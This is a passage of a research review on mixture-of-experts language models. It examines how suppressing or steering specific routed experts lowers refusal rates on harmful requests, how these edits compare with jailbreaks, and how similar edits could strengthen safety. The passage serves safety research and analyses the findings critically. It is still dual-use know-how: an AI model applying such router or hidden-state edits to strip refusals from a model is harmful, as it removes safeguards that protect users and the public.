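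Fayyaz and colleagues also steered models towards faithfulness, meaning answering from a supplied document rather than from memory. They compared expert use on the same question with and without the document, counting only the question's tokens. These tokens were identical, so any differences had to come from the context. Steering raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy from 81 to 97 per cent on documents with deliberately altered facts, and from 28 to 45 per cent on documents that contradicted one another. Accuracy on ordinary reading comprehension stayed at 95 per cent.

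The ranking method affected the results. Suppressing the top 500 experts by risk difference, which favours experts that run often, produced the rise to 97 per cent. Suppressing the top 500 by log-odds ratio, which favours experts whose rate changes most in relative terms, gave 82 per cent, almost the same as with no edit. Some of the effect may therefore depend on how often the chosen experts normally run. Suppressing random experts that run equally often would test this.

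### Keeping only experts that recur across samples

An expert can look important only because of which prompts were sampled. To reduce this risk, *SAFEX* (2025) draws several samples of prompts, lists the experts that run most often in each and keeps only those on every list. If an irrelevant expert had a 50% chance of appearing on each list, it would appear on all five lists from five independent samples only 1 time in 32.

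Resampling can't remove a bias that all the samples share. If harmful requests in the full collection tend to be shorter than other prompts, an expert that activates more often on short prompts will be on every list.

*SAFEX* applies the method to harmful requests, jailbreak versions of the same requests, and benign requests. It defines "safety control experts" as those on the lists for plain harmful requests but not on those for the jailbreak versions. The idea is that these experts help to produce refusals and that jailbreaks avoid them. To test this, the researchers suppressed the control experts and measured how often each model refused plain harmful requests:

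| Model | Suppressed experts | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 93.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 | 87.4% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 5 | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 | 70.8% | 51.2% |

There is no matching result for random experts, but another comparison is a partial substitute. Without resampling, the method chose 15 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and suppressing them lowered refusals only to 86.6 per cent. Suppressing the 12 stable experts lowered refusals further, so the number of experts suppressed can't explain the difference, although this is a single comparison in one model.

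A bigger problem is that the definition of a control expert doesn't use benign requests. *SAFEX* reports that routing on these requests resembles routing on plain harmful ones, so a "safety control expert" could be one that runs on any plainly worded request and runs less often when a jailbreak makes the wording unusual.

The jailbreak results also suggest that the control experts are only part of the explanation. Jailbreak prompts lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's refusals by 48.4 points, while suppressing the control experts lowered them by 22 points. If jailbreaks worked mainly by avoiding these experts, the two drops should have been closer.

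*SAFEX* argues that MoE models are especially vulnerable, citing the finding that jailbreaks lowered refusals by only 27.8 points in Qwen3-32B, a related model without experts. But Qwen3-32B uses about ten times as many parameters per token as its MoE counterpart, which could make it harder to jailbreak.

A second group, the "identification experts", ran often on both plain and jailbreak requests. Linear probes on their outputs distinguished harmful from benign requests better than probes on five randomly chosen nearby experts. This shows that the identification experts' outputs contain information about harmfulness, but not that the model uses it to refuse.

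### Damage to other abilities

A model with fewer refusals may have lost more than its tendency to refuse. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, a different team from the one behind *SAEM*, reran the methods from *SAFEX* and SteerMoE on six models. They combined SteerMoE with a jailbreak prompt. They also gave the models 228 questions from MMLU:

| Method | Harmful requests answered, six-model average | MMLU, six-model average | MMLU, Qwen3-30B-Instruct | MMLU, gpt-oss-20b |
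|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9% | 77.8% | 83.3% | 90.8% |
| *SAFEX* | 32.0% | 50.1% | 54.8% | 48.2% |
| SteerMoE and jailbreak prompt | 46.3% | 64.5% | 69.7% | 75.0% |

These losses are far too large to be noise, since the standard error of one model's score is about three points. Experts whose suppression lowers gpt-oss-20b's general knowledge score by more than 40 points can't be devoted only to refusal. However, if Zhang and colleagues kept the jailbreak prompt during the MMLU test, the prompt may have caused part of SteerMoE's loss. They also used both methods as baselines for their own method, so an independent rerun would be useful.

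Fayyaz and colleagues found little damage, but they used easier tests. They measured fluency and whether models still complied with 100 harmless requests, and a model can do well on both after losing much of its knowledge. Dahlke and colleagues made a much smaller edit, to 0.07 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's routed experts, which may be why MT-Bench showed no overall loss.

### How much refusal one expert's output contains

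Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in models without experts depends on a single direction in the hidden state. This direction is the average hidden state on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Subtracting it from the hidden state makes a model much less likely to refuse.

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, repeated this in three MoE models. They then calculated the same kind of direction from a single expert's output and measured how much of the effect it reproduced. In the "free" version, they searched experts in all layers, but only those that ran at different rates on harmful and harmless prompts. In the "fixed" version, they searched every expert in the layer where whole-layer steering had worked best.

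They tested each model with no system prompt, with a brief instruction to refuse harmful requests and with longer safety guidelines. The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful requests that the models answered, according to GPT-4o. The last two columns are partly calculated from the paper's ratios:

| Model | System prompt | Unmodified | Whole layer | One expert, free | One expert, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
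| gpt-oss-20b | None | 10 | 94 | 73 | 65 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Brief | 0 | 66 | 74 | 35 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Longer | 0 | 83 | 28 | 13 |
| Mixtral | None | 46 | 92 | 88 | 45 |
| Mixtral | Brief | 8 | 77 | 21 | 7 |
| Mixtral | Longer | 6 | 77 | 72 | 1 |
| OLMoE | None | 64 | 90 | 91 | 87 |
| OLMoE | Brief | 35 | 94 | 79 | 94 |
| OLMoE | Longer | 52 | 93 | 75 | 88 |

Marbut and colleagues report that a single expert recovers on average 78 per cent of the full effect when its location is free and 54 per cent when it is fixed. These figures are somewhat too high because they divide one success rate by the other without subtracting the unmodified model's rate. By that measure, the unmodified model would already recover 27 per cent on average, and 71 per cent for OLMoE without a system prompt. Counting only the increase over the unmodified model gives about 73 per cent when the location is free and 45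 per cent when it is fixed. In Mixtral, the expert with a fixed location had no positive effect.

The gap suggests that refusal is spread across the model. The layer where whole-layer steering works best often doesn't contain the best single expert. Part of the refusal direction also bypasses the experts through attention and the residual stream. Safety system prompts weakened the fixed versions in gpt-oss-20b and Mixtral. Marbut and colleagues suggest that attention handles refusals prompted by instructions while experts handle refusals learned in training, but they haven't tested attention separately.

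A recovery of 73 or 78 per cent also doesn't show that the chosen expert normally produces most of the refusal. An expert's output differs between harmful and harmless prompts partly because its input already differs. To calculate the refusal direction, Marbut and colleagues forced the expert to process every token, including those the router would have sent elsewhere. They then subtracted the direction in proportion to the router's probability for that expert, even where the router had not selected it. The experiment shows that the expert's output contains a usable refusal direction, but not what would happen if the expert stopped running.

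### Whether routing identifies the right experts

Marbut and colleagues next compared experts whose routing differed greatly between harmful and harmless prompts with experts chosen at random from the rest of the model. Both groups had passed the same initial screening for steering potential. If routing differences identify the experts that matter for refusal, steering with the first group should have worked better.

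It did so only in gpt-oss-20b. Averaged over the three system prompts, steering with these experts succeeded on 24 per cent of requests, compared with 12 per cent for random ones. The figures were 12 and 19 per cent in Mixtral, and 34 and 32 per cent in OLMoE. Marbut and colleagues conclude that routing statistics don't reliably predict which experts give effective steering directions. The exception is notable because gpt-oss-20b is the only reasoning model of the three, but it differs from the others in many other ways.

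They may have missed some relevant experts because they counted only the highest-scoring expert for each token. In gpt-oss-20b, the top expert has only about 1.1 times the weight of the fourth, so this count leaves out three experts that contribute almost as much.

They also counted experts only on the last five tokens of the prompt. They point out that this may identify experts that respond to harmful content rather than those that help to produce a refusal. Fayyaz and colleagues counted experts on the reply, so the negative result applies less directly to SteerMoE than to Dahlke and colleagues' method, which also used the prompt.

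### Topic changes routing more than refusal does

Zhang and colleagues tested directly whether routing changes when a model refuses. They gave models the same harmful request with a refusal and with a compliant reply already written, so that only the reply differed. For each layer, they listed the eight experts with the most routing weight over the reply and counted how many the two lists shared. For comparison, they did the same with refusals of two different requests:

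| Model | Refusal and compliance, same request | Refusals of different requests |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.92 | 5.34 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 7.18 | 6.71 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.84 | 5.79 |

In all three models, changing the request altered the list of experts more than changing the reply from refusal to compliance did. The difference is large in gpt-oss-20b but only about half an expert in Qwen3. Refusals of different requests shared fewer experts, which is striking because refusals usually have similar wording. The request evidently still influences routing while the model processes the reply.

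In another test, Zhang and colleagues paired harmful requests with benign rewrites that kept the topic and sentence structure. They compared the router's probabilities using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.10 for the matched pairs and about 0.23 for random pairs in which both requests were harmful or both were benign. Harmful intent therefore had some effect on routing, though part of the difference within matched pairs may come from the words that had to change.

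These results don't rule out refusal experts, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A list of the eight busiest experts will mostly contain experts that run on all kinds of text. If a less busy expert ran on 1 per cent of the tokens in a compliant reply and 5 per cent of those in a refusal, the list might not change, but SteerMoE's risk difference could still detect that expert. The two findings are compatible if refusal changes how often some experts run but leaves most of the routing unchanged.

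### Steering the hidden state also changes routing

In an MoE model, editing the hidden state usually changes the routing too, although it is often treated as an alternative to editing the router. As with a backtracking direction, adding a vector $v$ just before the router changes the logits by $Wv$, which can alter both the gate weights and which experts are selected. In the toy layer, suppose $Wv$ adds 0.4 to expert 1's logit and subtracts 0.2 from expert 4's. Expert 1's logit rises to 0.9 and expert 4's falls to 0.8, so expert 1 replaces expert 4. The later layers then receive a hidden state that reflects both the added vector and the change of expert.

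Zhang and colleagues found that these changes can build up. When they steered Mixtral, the cosine distance between the steered and unsteered router logits, which is 0 when they point in the same direction, rose from 0.038 in layer 17 to 0.119 in layer 27. With four existing steering methods, Mixtral complied with an average of 9.5 per cent of harmful requests, but this rose to 51.8 per cent when the researchers kept the original routing.

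Marbut and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the same model. Their whole-layer steering succeeded on 77 to 92 per cent of requests without correcting the routing, and they write that MoE routing doesn't hinder steering. One possible reason for the difference is the number of edited layers. Marbut and colleagues changed one layer, after searching for the one that worked best, while Zhang and colleagues' own method changes 20 of Mixtral's 32 layers. If the four existing methods also changed many layers, their routing would have had more chances to drift. The two studies also used different judges and system prompts.

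Keeping the original routing also tests whether the router's choices produce refusal. If they did, restoring them should have protected refusal, but compliance became more common. The test is imperfect because the original routing may not be that of a refusal once a reply has begun to comply. At the end of the prompt, however, the original routing is usually that of a model about to refuse, and a steered model can evidently comply despite having it.

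This is consistent with the suppression experiments. Suppressing an expert removes whatever it would have added to the residual stream, including any part of the refusal direction, whether or not the router chose that expert because the request was harmful. An expert can therefore affect refusal even if its selection doesn't indicate refusal. Similarly, RouteVerify found that readable information about correctness need not determine a verdict. *RASET* (2026) also targets the experts that harmful requests already activate, rather than changing which experts the router selects.

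### Protective uses

A developer could use the same kinds of edit to make a model safer. Forcing a few experts made Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral refuse more harmful requests, and all the models that Fayyaz and colleagues tested still complied with the 100 harmless requests. But 100 requests is a small test set, and forced experts run on every token, including in ordinary conversations. A developer would also need to know how the edit affects accuracy and responses to borderline requests, such as medical questions about overdoses.

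Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that steering can also improve truthfulness if the routing stays close to the original. On 200 questions that invite common misconceptions, six models chose the truthful answer an average of 41.0 per cent of the time without steering and 42.2 per cent with a standard steering method. The best version of Zhang and colleagues' method, which limits changes to the routing, raised the average to 58.6 per cent. Not all of this gain comes from preserving the routing, because the two methods also calculate the steering direction differently.

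*MASCing* (2026) proposes masks that adjust expert activity, so that a developer can adapt one model to different safety objectives without retraining it. For example, a children's tutor and a tool for security researchers need to refuse different requests. The results from *SAFEX* and SteerMoE suggest that each mask would need its own tests of general ability, since a mask chosen for one behaviour may remove experts that other behaviours depend on.

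Other proposals build protection into training. *RASA* takes routing into account during safety alignment, and *SafeMoE* is designed to keep a model safe during fine-tuning by controlling how it routes harmful inputs. If safety training changes only the experts that harmful requests usually reach, a model may refuse reliably on its normal routes but not on others. Anyone who can edit an open model's router can use such weaknesses to reduce refusals.

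*SEAL* (2026) instead aims to strengthen safety through the shared expert, which router edits can't suppress. DeepSeek-R1 already has a shared expert, yet Dahlke and colleagues reduced the model's refusals by suppressing routed experts, so a shared expert is not enough to preserve refusals without suitable training. *SEAL* also can't be applied directly to gpt-oss or Qwen3-30B-A3B, which have no shared experts.

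Routing edits made for other purposes may also affect safety. Running fewer experts per token saves computation, but it could remove experts that contribute to refusals. Suppressing planning experts to shorten reasoning carries the same risk, and the accuracy tests that Wang and colleagues ran wouldn't detect a loss of refusals. Comparing responses to harmful and harmless requests before and after the edit would show whether it made the model less safe.
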